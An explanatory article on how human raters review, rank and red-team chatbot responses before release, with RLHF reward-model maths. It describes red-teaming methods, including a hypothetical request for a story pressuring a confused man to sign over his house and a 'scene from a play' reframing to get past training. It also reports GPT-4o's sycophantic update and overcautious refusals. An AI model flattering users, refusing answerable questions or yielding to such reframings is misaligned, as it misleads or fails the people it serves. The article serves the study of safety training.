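# Human review of chatbot responses before public release: how raters edit, rank and filter unwanted content, and the conditions they work in

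## Why do people review a chatbot's responses before it is released?

Before the public can use a chatbot, paid workers called raters read its responses and correct them, rank them against alternatives or mark them as harmful. Companies also call these workers annotators, labellers or AI trainers. Developers use raters' judgements to train the model, to build automatic filters around it, and to help decide whether a new version is fit to release. The main training technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), began in experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, and researchers later used it to improve summaries of text. In January 2022 OpenAI made models trained this way the default on its service for software developers, and Google, Anthropic and other companies also adopted the technique.

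The usual example is a pair of launches in November 2022. Meta released a demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists trained on textbooks, reference works and 48 million papers. Users soon posted its fabrications. When the blog AI Weirdness gave it the start of a sentence about spacecraft flybys of Pluto, Galactica wrote that the New Horizons probe had made 17, though it made only one. Gizmodo reported another fabrication, a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta took the demo down after three days.

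OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on 30 November, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice*, published in The New York Times, reports that the two chatbots used the same fundamental technology, but that OpenAI had spent the preceding months preparing ChatGPT with hundreds of hired people. They showed an early version how to respond, rated its responses and corrected its mistakes. Galactica had no such preparation. Ross Taylor, the first author of the Galactica paper, later wrote that an overstretched team of eight had released "a base model without checks", with four disclaimers about false output (statement reproduced in Willison, 2023).

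The launches of Galactica and ChatGPT can't show whether ChatGPT's raters made the difference, because neither model was launched both with and without raters. The models also differed in their training text and purpose, and ChatGPT had a separate filter. Meta presented Galactica as an aid to science, where invented references make a tool much less useful, while OpenAI presented ChatGPT as something to talk to. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) points out that ChatGPT also produced confident falsehoods from the start. In the same article, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, said that Galactica invented facts less often than other models, and that the public had expected a product when Meta meant it as a research project. Galactica's withdrawal and ChatGPT's popularity measure how people reacted to the models, not how often each was wrong.

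Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, came much closer to a fair test. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on the work of about 40 raters and compared the result, InstructGPT, with the original. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Raters who had not contributed to the training preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is good evidence that review makes people like a model's responses more, but it is harder to tell whether review makes a model safer.

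### What a base model learns

A base model is a language model that has learnt only to continue text. During this stage, called pre-training, the model works through an enormous collection of writing. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives the example "instead of turning left, she turned ___". Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. For a text made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training pushes up this sum:

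log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To write, the finished model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

Training counts every token equally, whether or not the text is true, decent or useful, so a racist rant carries as much weight per token as an encyclopedia entry. If the training text contains abuse, conspiracy theories and instructions for making weapons, a model that predicts it well will be able to produce more of all three. Much of the text may be ordinary online conversation. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) note in *Galactica* that social media conversations made up half the training text of PaLM, a Google model. They also suspect that OPT, an earlier Meta model, learned many of its discriminatory associations from Reddit posts.

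A base model continues text rather than answering questions. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a January 2022 post from OpenAI, gives an example in which GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It produced more requests, such as to explain the theory of gravity or the big bang theory to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation, since the prompt could easily come from a list of exercises, but it is useless as a response. Given the same prompt, InstructGPT began to tell the story of people going to the moon.

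### What developers want to keep out

Ouyang and colleagues had raters fill in a form about each response, and the items on the form show roughly what counts as unwanted.

| Kind of content | What the raters marked | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or dangerous | Harmful advice; encouraging violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm, or failing to discourage them | Working instructions for a weapon |
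| Hateful, sexual or violent | Denigrating a protected class, such as a religious group; sexual content; violent content | A slur presented as a joke |
| False | "Hallucination", meaning invented information | Galactica's 17 flybys of Pluto |
| Unhelpful or badly toned | Failing to follow the instruction; unsuitable for a customer assistant; voicing opinions or moral judgements | GPT-3's list of further exercises |

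The rows overlap. For example, a fake study in favour of eating crushed glass is both false and dangerous to anyone who believes it. Not every item on the form is a fault in itself. A user may have asked for an opinion, but OpenAI's 2023 post gives "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" as an example of its guidance to raters.

The last row, unhelpfulness, probably accounts for most of the reviewers' work. Sexual, violent and hateful responses to prompts from OpenAI's customers were so rare that Ouyang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between their models on those items. Unhelpfulness also includes too much caution, so a developer cannot make a good chatbot just by minimizing every risk. In the post that introduced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) warned that training a model to be more cautious makes it decline questions that it can answer correctly.

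### Why the judgement falls to people

Developers can't clean the training text by hand instead of reviewing responses, because there is too much of it. Galactica's training text came to 106 billion tokens, and a person reading it as a full-time job at 250 words a minute would need more than two thousand years to finish. That collection is small for the field; GPT-3's had at least 300 billion tokens.

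Developers can select a model's training sources carefully, but Galactica suggests that this reduces abusive language more than it improves truthfulness. Its makers trained it mostly on scientific papers. When they gave it 5,000 opening phrases from a standard test of abusive language, an automatic classifier rated its continuations much less toxic than those of other models. Its answers were only slightly more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects, the largest Galactica model chose the true answer 26% of the time, against 21% for OPT and 19% for BLOOM, another large model. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the training data alone could not explain the poor scores. One problem is that a model can combine parts of true sentences into a false one. The statement about Pluto, for example, has a date, a distance and a number of the right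 type, all in the right places. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, an article by two researchers in The Conversation, also reported that the overconfident errors were far worse on contentious or harmful social topics, so careful selection of sources had not solved that problem either.

People review a chatbot's responses because the text that goes into it cannot guarantee what comes out, and no formula can judge the result. In its January 2022 post, OpenAI said it used human preferences because the problems are "complex and subjective" and simple automatic measures do not fully capture them. People do not have an exact definition of harm either. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters whether a response was "potentially harmful", but replaced the question with the narrower items in the table because it took too much guessing about how the text would later be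 used. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has gone further and said that only a person can tell whether a text reads like something a human would write. That now looks too strong, since developers use other models for some of the judging, though people still have to supply the standard those models apply.

A fixed rule is even harder to write because the right response depends on context. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith consider a user who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The answer could help someone make a poisonous compound, but it is also basic safety information. A question about the tactics of people who prey on children could come from a predator or a worried parent, and a list of forbidden words would treat both the same. Ouyang and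 colleagues observe that even plainly toxic text has a proper use when someone needs examples to train a system to detect it.

Askell and Carlsmith grant that rules are more predictable than judgement, make violations easier to spot and are harder to talk a model out of. They keep a short list of absolute prohibitions, including serious help with weapons that could cause mass casualties and any sexual material involving children, but leave most other cases to judgement because rules "often fail to anticipate every situation". Written guidelines for raters cannot cover every situation either. OpenAI admitted in 2023 that it could not predict everything users would type, so it described a few categories, had raters apply them to sample responses, and relied on the model to generalise from those samples.

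### Where people enter on the way to release

The path from base model to public chatbot varies between companies, but the stages are roughly these.

1. Pre-training produces the base model. Engineers choose and filter the text, and raters have no part in it.
2. Raters write demonstrations, which are model answers for the chatbot to imitate. The developer then fine-tunes the base model on them, that is, trains it further on a small, chosen set of examples. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. For ChatGPT, the raters wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them.
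3. Raters make comparisons. The model writes several responses to one prompt, and a rater ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, which predicts what raters would prefer. Further training then steers the chatbot towards responses that score well, without a person reading each one.
4. Raters label examples of hateful, sexual or violent text, as workers in Kenya did for OpenAI, and the developer uses the labels to train a content filter.
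5. Red teamers, who may be staff, contractors or outside experts, deliberately try to make the model produce unwanted content.
6. In final testing, raters judge the candidate version on prompts that it has not met in training. Ouyang and colleagues took theirs from customers whose data they had kept out of the training set.

The steps don't always happen in the numbered order. OpenAI went through several rounds of ranking and retraining for ChatGPT, and developers may fine-tune a model again after red teamers find a weakness. The instructions to raters can also change. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, even when a request was potentially harmful, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in January 2022 that a model that follows instructions better may also be easier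 to misuse, because it follows harmful instructions better.

Stages two and three change what the model tends to write. For InstructGPT, they took less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pre-training. OpenAI described the effect as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, with only a limited capacity to teach new ones. Fine-tuning therefore seems to erase little of what the base model learned. It makes certain kinds of response less likely, but not impossible.

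A content filter checks the text going into or coming out of the model and blocks unwanted content or attaches a warning, without changing those tendencies. It can catch what training has missed, but it cannot turn a bad response into a good one, and it makes mistakes. ChatGPT launched with both kinds of protection, and OpenAI said it expected the filter to let some unsafe content through and block some harmless content.

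The two methods are still separate in current products. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that prevent certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. For the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported broadly similar test scores when the safety classifiers did not trigger. When they did, Fable 5 scored about as well as the earlier Opus 4.8.

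People review every new version of a chatbot before its release, and by then the public has usually been using the previous version for months. OpenAI relied on public use of an earlier version to train InstructGPT. The first versions learnt from prompts that raters had made up, because few people sent instructions to the original GPT-3. OpenAI then put an early version online in January 2021, and most of the later training prompts came from people trying it out. OpenAI showed these users a recurring notice that it might train on what they typed. The researchers took no more than 200 prompts from any one user and removed personal information.

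ChatGPT's launch served the same purpose. OpenAI offered it free as a "research preview", asked users to report bad responses and the filter's mistakes, and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. The company still works this way. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says it assesses models both before and after deployment because theory cannot predict every problem. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully match it.

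Taylor wrote that Meta's team, too, had released the Galactica demo partly to learn what scientific questions people would ask a language model. Those questions would have been useful for later fine-tuning and RLHF, but journalists asked about other things, and the demo closed before the model had been through either.

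## What does a rater do with a response?

A rater usually works through a queue of short tasks on a web page. Each task has a prompt, one or more responses and a form, and the developer learns only what the rater enters on the form. Developers tend to combine several kinds of task, because ticking the better of two responses doesn't record why it was better, and marking a broken rule doesn't record whether the response was otherwise any good.

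Suppose a user writes, "My father has dementia and keeps asking where my mother is. She died last year. Do I have to tell him every time?" and the model produces three responses. The practical one advises the user to respond to the feeling behind the question, perhaps by asking the father to talk about the mother, but wrongly adds that he will get over any upset within minutes because he will forget it. The lecture insists on honesty, warns against deceiving vulnerable people and recommends a doctor. The flattering one calls the user a wonderful child who can't go wrong and adds, "I know what that's like."

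### Writing, choosing and scoring

A rater writing a demonstration sees only the prompt and composes the whole response. This gives the model a complete example of what to mention first, how much to write and how warm to be. It doesn't show the model what to avoid, since a good answer about dementia doesn't indicate that the lecture is worse. The quality of a demonstration also depends on its writer, and a rater who knows little about dementia could easily make the same mistake about forgetting.

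Some developers use few human demonstrations or none. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained an Anthropic chatbot on comparisons without a demonstration stage. They also hired professional writers to write high-quality responses, then asked crowdworkers, people who take small paid tasks online, to compare these with the model's. The crowdworkers preferred the model's responses about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn that this result may not hold for real-world tasks, and nobody in the test was trying to trick the model.

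Models wrote most of the examples that Meta used to fine-tune Llama 3, a family of models it released in 2024. For each prompt from Meta's raters, a recent version of the chatbot typically produced 10 to 30 responses, and a reward model picked the best.

Comparing two responses takes less skill than writing one. Someone who couldn't write good advice about dementia may still see at once that a practical response is better than a lecture. In Bai and colleagues' study, a crowdworker typed a request, saw two responses from the same model or different ones, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. Anthropic let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, and spot-checked their writing rather than their choices. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and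 automate".

The developer learns only which response won the comparison. One rater may prefer the practical response because it is kind and another because it is short, but both choices are recorded the same way, and the record doesn't separate the false sentence from the rest of the response. It also doesn't show when both responses are bad. If the model produces only the lecture and the flattery, the rater still has to choose one.

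Ranking extends the same judgement to more responses. A rater who puts the practical response first, the flattering one second and the lecture last has made three pairwise comparisons while reading the prompt only once. Ranking n responses gives n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so four responses give six and nine give 36. This is efficient, but a ranking doesn't show how much better one response is than another. The flattering response could be nearly as good as the practical one or barely better than the lecture.

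Scoring each response on a scale shows how far apart the responses are. The rater might give the practical response six out of seven and the other two a two each, or give all three a low score if none is fit to send. But people use scales differently, so one rater's five may be another's three. Google used this method for LaMDA, an earlier dialogue model. Bai and colleagues contrast LaMDA with their own model because LaMDA's raters gave absolute ratings.

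For Llama 3, Meta combined choosing with scoring. Raters held conversations with the models and at each turn saw responses from two of them, which Meta had trained differently so that their strengths would vary. The rater chose one response and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. Meta trained only on pairs from the top two levels and discarded those with similar responses. A rater who thought the practical response only slightly better than the lecture would therefore not have affected this part of the training.

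### Marking broken rules and rewriting

DeepMind (2022), Google's AI laboratory, broke good dialogue down into rules in ordinary language for an experimental chatbot called Sparrow and asked raters about each rule separately. One rule was "Do not pretend to have a human identity". In a sample conversation, a user asked Sparrow whether it would go to space, and it replied that it was a computer program and couldn't go anywhere.

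Under that rule, the flattering response to the dementia prompt fails because it includes "I know what that's like". If raters only had to choose the better of two responses, the same words might have helped it win, since many people would find them comforting. When raters are asked about the rule, the developer learns what was wrong and can train a reward model to recognise that fault.

Rules only cover the faults that somebody thought to write down. The lecture probably breaks none of them, although it is close to useless for a person whose father is asking the same question for the fifth time that day. DeepMind therefore also asked raters to compare responses. When raters compared factual statements, they saw the evidence Sparrow had found for its claims. On factual questions, this evidence supported the response 78% of the time. A rater who could see a source would have been more likely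 to notice that the claim about forgetting was false.

Raters for Gemini, Google's main chatbot, also compare responses and score them in the same task. In *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, published in The Guardian, Bansal (2025) interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a vendor that supplies raters to Google. One described reading a prompt, either from a user or made up, and choosing which of two responses fitted the guidelines better. She then rated it for any violations. She also judged whether a response was true and, separately, whether it cited accurate sources. A response could therefore win the comparison and still lose marks for accuracy.

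A low mark or a broken rule doesn't show the model what it should have written. For Llama 3, Meta added a step in which raters improved the response they had just chosen. They could edit the text themselves or give the model feedback to revise it. In the dementia example, the rater would delete the claim about forgetting and might add that a person can stay upset after forgetting why. Meta then had three versions, ranked from best to worst: the edited response, the chosen one and the rejected one. The edited response can also serve as a demonstration.

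A rater who edits a response shows which sentences are at fault and how to fix them. But the rater starts from what the model has already written, so editing a response that lectures the user will probably produce a shorter, kinder lecture. Editing also takes more expertise than comparing responses. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined GlobalLogic in 2024, told Bansal that she began editing and rating responses after less than a week of training. One day she had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about. She pictured someone who had just been diagnosed searching for the information she was editing.

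### Trying to make the model fail

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic organised its red teaming. 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks, and each attack went roughly as follows.

1. The worker read a warning about sensitive content, picked a topic within their own tolerance and wrote a short description of the plan.
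2. They talked to the chatbot, trying "to get it to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Anthropic suggested some topics but asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one subject.
3. After each message they saw two responses and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic asked for four rounds, though many conversations were shorter.
4. At the end they rated their own success from 0, "not successful", to 4, "very successful".

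A red teamer could begin with the same prompt about dementia, receive the same sympathetic advice, and then ask for a story in which the dead mother wants the father to sign over the house. If one response declines and the other drafts the story, the red teamer picks the draft. A rater who judged only ordinary prompts might never see the chatbot help with this kind of fraud, because few users would ask for it.

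Ganguli and colleagues had workers choose the more harmful of two responses for two reasons. A model's responses vary from one attempt to the next, so showing two gave the worker twice as many chances to catch a bad one. It also produced pairs in which the worker had labelled one response as more harmful. Anthropic used these pairs to train a reward model to give harmful responses low scores, so training discourages responses like the one the worker picked.

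The more harmful of two responses may still be harmless. In one version of the experiment, the software generated 16 responses and showed the worker only the two scored as least harmful by a reward model, so the difference between them could be trivial. The rating from 0 to 4 distinguishes these cases by showing whether the attack achieved anything. Ganguli and colleagues also asked workers how harmful the responses were and how easily someone could act on them, but they saw no clear pattern in the answers and did not report them.

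The method also affects what the model can learn. Each conversation continued from the more harmful response, so it tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues, who used the same task, chose this method to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but thought it was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. Conversations about the house would contain many examples of the chatbot helping with the fraud, but few of it refusing and still helping with the father's distress.

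This is one reason to collect judgements of helpfulness separately. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one kind of judgement did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model trained only on red teamers' choices would probably give the lecture about honesty a very high score. Training on both kinds together worked much better, and the resulting chatbot could be helpful while politely refusing harmful requests.

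### Project Lily

In OpenAI's Project Lily, contractors do several of these tasks on prompts from real users. Cox (2026) described the project in *Inside 'Project Lily'* for the news site 404 Media, after seeing instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and some of the prompts. OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors for the project, which has three stages.

1. The reviewer picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation.
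2. The reviewer summarises what they believe the user is asking ChatGPT to do.
3. The reviewer rates and criticises a set of ChatGPT's responses to that prompt.

The summary records how a reviewer understood the prompt, which a score or ranking leaves out. One reviewer may read the dementia prompt as a question about what is right, while another may see a tired person asking for permission to stop. They will probably rate the lecture differently, and their summaries show that they also disagree about what the person was asking.

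One aim of the project is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less likely to put flattering users or agreeing with them ahead of accuracy. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 made it endorse harmful and delusional statements, and OpenAI withdrew the update four days later. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Cox notes that several lawsuits allege GPT-4o's flattery contributed to users' suicides.

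The other aim is to stop ChatGPT from describing itself as if it were human. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which summarises 404 Media's reporting, ChatGPT may write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". Reviewers also look for condescension, emojis and "AI-speak".

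OpenAI also wants the style to be "clear, natural and appropriately warm", so reviewers have to separate warmth from feigned empathy. "That sounds exhausting" would probably pass, though it is very close to the forbidden phrase. One reviewer complained that the instructions constantly change and often contradict each other. Project Lily's reviewers also flag only obvious factual mistakes, so the plausible claim that a man with dementia will soon get over his grief might get through. Tech Times UK infers that other teams check accuracy. Contractors are supposed to make these judgements themselves, and Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several had lost their jobs for using AI instead.

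Using real conversations creates a privacy problem. Reviewers don't see usernames, but above the prompt they sometimes see a "user memories summary" of what the person has used ChatGPT for, which may include where they live. For the person asking about their father, the summary could combine his illness, their employer and their town, even if they mentioned each on a different day. In some prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself, which suggests they did not expect a person to read it.

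OpenAI replied that it first passes conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. On its page about the filter, OpenAI warns that it can miss unusual identifiers and can remove too much or too little when it has little context, especially in short texts. OpenAI also instructs reviewers to escalate any task that contains personal information, but they have already read the information by then.

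Users can opt out of having their conversations used to improve the models, but it is less clear how many know that people may read them. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users this, and pointed to a help page only after the story appeared. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review, but only for users who have switched on the setting that lets it use their conversations to improve its models, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google displays a notice in Gemini that humans review some saved chats.

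Constantin argues that removing names does not settle the legal question in Europe. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient can identify them. That case concerned an EU banking authority, so it doesn't decide whether OpenAI's settings and help page are enough. In the United States, two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

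### Who decides what is unwanted?

Raters on these projects work from quite different definitions of a bad response. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined in its red-teaming study because the idea is complex and subjective. DeepMind wrote rules, and OpenAI's guides for Project Lily are detailed enough to cover particular phrases.

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the wording of a task affects whose judgement the rater supplies. A rater asked which response best fits company policy tries to answer as the developer would. A rater asked whether most people would find a response offensive gives evidence about public opinion. A rater asked whether the system should be able to produce the response at all helps to make the rule. The answers to these questions can differ. A rater might think a comforting untruth is the kindest thing to tell the father, expect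 most people to agree, and still mark the advice down because the company's guidelines discourage deception.

Coyne recommends splitting a judgement into separate questions and deciding for each one whose view should count. For the dementia prompt, a developer could ask nurses whether the advice is accurate and ask a representative sample of the public whether its tone is cold. This would be slower and more expensive than asking one rater which response is better, but the developer would know what the answers meant.

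Guidelines for commercial chatbots seem mostly to require raters to apply the company's view of what is unwanted, which covers more than dangerous content. According to leaked instructions, raters on projects for Google and Meta had to flag or rewrite responses that sounded "preachy". A lecture is an obvious example, even if nothing in it is false or dangerous. The instruction probably helps to correct the excess caution that safety training can produce, but it also leaves raters with some awkward decisions. Advice to see a doctor is tiresome if a user only wants to know what to say to their confused father at dinner, but it is good advice if the father's confusion has suddenly got worse.

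Companies change their guidelines, sometimes within months. In December 2024, Google told contractors working on Gemini to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise, including those on healthcare, and instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. In April 2025, Bansal reports, GlobalLogic gave its raters new guidelines on safety violations. Repeating hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, violence, gore or lies no longer counted as a violation, as long as Gemini had not generated the content itself.

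Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer who had rated Google's AI since March 2024, said that the model could not use racial slurs at all until February 2025, when a change let it repeat a slur that the user had typed but not introduce one. She said the same change applied to pornographic material.

Some such exception is reasonable, because a user who pastes in an abusive message and asks what a word means, or wants help reporting it, needs a chatbot that can discuss the text. But the document's test, as Bansal describes it, is where the words came from, not what the user wants them for. The exception would therefore seem to cover a user who types a slur and asks the model to work it into an insult, as well as one who wants to understand it.

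Google said its AI policies on hate speech had not changed. That statement does not cover the other material in the document, such as pornography and gore. A vendor's instructions to raters could also change while the company's policy stays the same. Bansal points out that in December 2024 Google added an exception to its public rules on generative AI for content that does the public much more good than harm, for instance in teaching or the arts. The timing fits the raters' new guidelines, but a rater who sees only the prompt and response may be unable to tell whether that benefit exists.

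Google also said that raters' judgements are one of many measures of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Even if that is true, changing the guidelines changes what the ratings mean. Raters who stop counting repeated slurs as violations will report fewer violations, and Gemini will look safer on that measure even though it hasn't changed.

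## How does a downvote make a response less likely?

A rater's choice affects a chatbot only once the developer trains on it. Ouyang and colleagues turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three training steps, which used demonstrations, comparisons and a reward model's scores. Each step had its own prompts. Later systems, including Meta's Llama chatbots, built on this method.

| Step | Prompts written by raters | Prompts from customers | What raters added |
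|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | A model answer |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The demonstrations were less varied than the first figure suggests, because raters often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made several prompts from it by picking different examples each time.

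Fine-tuning on demonstrations works like pre-training, with the rater's answer as the text to predict. Ouyang and colleagues trained their model on the same demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, but they continued because raters liked its responses more after further passes.

### Turning rankings into scores

A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. The original layer gives a probability for every possible next token, while the new one gives a single number, the score, for a whole response to a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues trained even their 175-billion-parameter chatbot with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, because training a larger reward model was unstable and would have taken far more computing power.

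The 33,207 prompts in the second row of the table gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, at six to 36 per ranking, before the researchers dropped ties. These pairs overlap a great deal, since each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, meaning it fitted the particular responses in the training set and got worse at judging others. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. This also took less computation, because the model had to read each response only once.

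To get from choices to scores, the researchers needed an assumption about how the two are related. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two responses to it, r(x, A) is the score of response A, and exp(z) is e raised to the power z. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

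For each comparison, training then tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

With the natural logarithm, the loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the response the rater chose is two points ahead, and 2.13 when it is two points behind. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss, so it raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones.

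The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the researchers shifted the scores to make the demonstrations average zero.

The reward model is useful because it also scores responses that no rater has seen. If raters often reject responses that contain "I know what that's like", it can learn to give a low score to a new response with the same phrase or one with a similar meaning. In a test with five groups of raters, reward models correctly predicted only 72% of the choices made by raters whose work had trained them, and 70% of those made by the group left out of the training.

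### Changing the chatbot without letting it drift

In the last step, the chatbot responds to one of the customers' prompts, and the reward model scores the response. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares the score with an estimate of what the chatbot would normally get. PPO makes the response's tokens more probable if the score is above the estimate and less probable if it is below. Ouyang and colleagues repeated this for 256,000 responses, or about eight per prompt. Their 40 or so raters could not have ranked nearly that many with the same care.

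The chatbot doesn't simply try to get the highest score. The researchers subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model they had started with, so the quantity to maximise, averaged over the chatbot's responses, was:

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

In this formula, y is the response, π(y | x) is the probability that the chatbot in training gives it, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the model gave it before reinforcement learning began. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If a response has become twice as probable, the penalty is β × 0.69. The average of the logarithm over the chatbot's own responses is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so papers usually call the penalty the "KL penalty".

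The penalty is there because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text that resembles the responses it learnt from. Without it, the chatbot could move towards strange responses that score well but that people dislike. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty keeps the chatbot's responses varied, because training on the score alone could leave the chatbot giving one high-scoring answer every time.

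Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard tests, including some of reading comprehension. To limit the damage, Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pre-training text into this step, with eight pieces of text for every response.

If training worked perfectly, it would end at a particular set of probabilities, which Rafailov and colleagues write as:

new π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

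Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to the prompt add up to one. The rest of the formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that depends on its score. Differences in score change the probabilities a lot when β is small and only slightly when it is large.

### A worked example

The red teamer in the last section asked for a story in which a dead woman wants her confused husband to sign over the house. Suppose the model can only give a safe response, which declines and offers help with the husband's distress, or a harmful one, which drafts the story. Before reinforcement learning, it gives the harmful response 70% of the time. Raters who compare the two prefer the safe one 80% of the time.

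The Bradley–Terry model converts that 80% into a score gap by solving σ(gap) = 0.8, which gives ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The minority's votes keep the gap from growing larger during training. At a gap of 1.39, the average loss is 0.50. At a gap of 3, the loss on the majority's votes would be lower, but the loss on the minority's would rise by more, increasing the average to 0.65.

With β = 0.5, the odds in favour of the safe response grow by a factor of exp(ln 4 / 0.5) = 4² = 16. The odds were 0.3 to 0.7 and are now 4.8 to 0.7, so the harmful response has a probability of 0.7 / 5.5, or 13%. The same sum for other values of β gives:

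| β | Factor in favour of the safe response | Probability of the harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 256 | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | About 1 million | About 2 in a million |

The downvotes make the harmful response less likely, but at β = 0.25, if a million people sent the prompt, about 9,000 would still get it. The multiplying factor can be tiny but is never zero, so a response that was possible before training remains possible afterwards.

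The example works if the 70% is the combined probability of every draft of the story and all the drafts have the same score. Any single draft of a few hundred words is extremely improbable, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

Real training also stops before it reaches the formula's end point. InstructGPT was trained with a β of 0.02, which by the formula would make the harmful response in the example practically impossible. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes even weaker penalties, 0.01 or 0.005 depending on the size of the model, but Meta trained for only 200 to 400 rounds of updates and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. A chatbot trained like this probably stops short of the end point and keeps more of the unwanted behaviour than the formula predicts.

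A harmful response whose probability has fallen to 1% for one prompt may be much more likely for another, because the model wasn't trained on every way of asking for the story. If a user calls it a scene from a play, the model may start from different probabilities and produce a response that the reward model would have scored differently.

Deletion wouldn't obviously be better. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A good model should be able to recognise it, if only to correct it, but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers. A chatbot that could not produce a manipulative letter might also be worse at recognising one.

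Small changes in the votes can have a large effect. With β = 0.25, if only 70% of raters had preferred the safe response, the harmful one's final probability would have been 7% instead of 0.9%. The usual method treats disagreement between raters as noise that averages out over many comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that this fails if something pushes many raters in the same direction, whatever the cause. They suggest that long exposure to distressing material might do so, in which case the reward model would learn the shift and reinforcement learning could amplify it. They propose tests of this hypothesis but report no results.

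### Separate scores for safety

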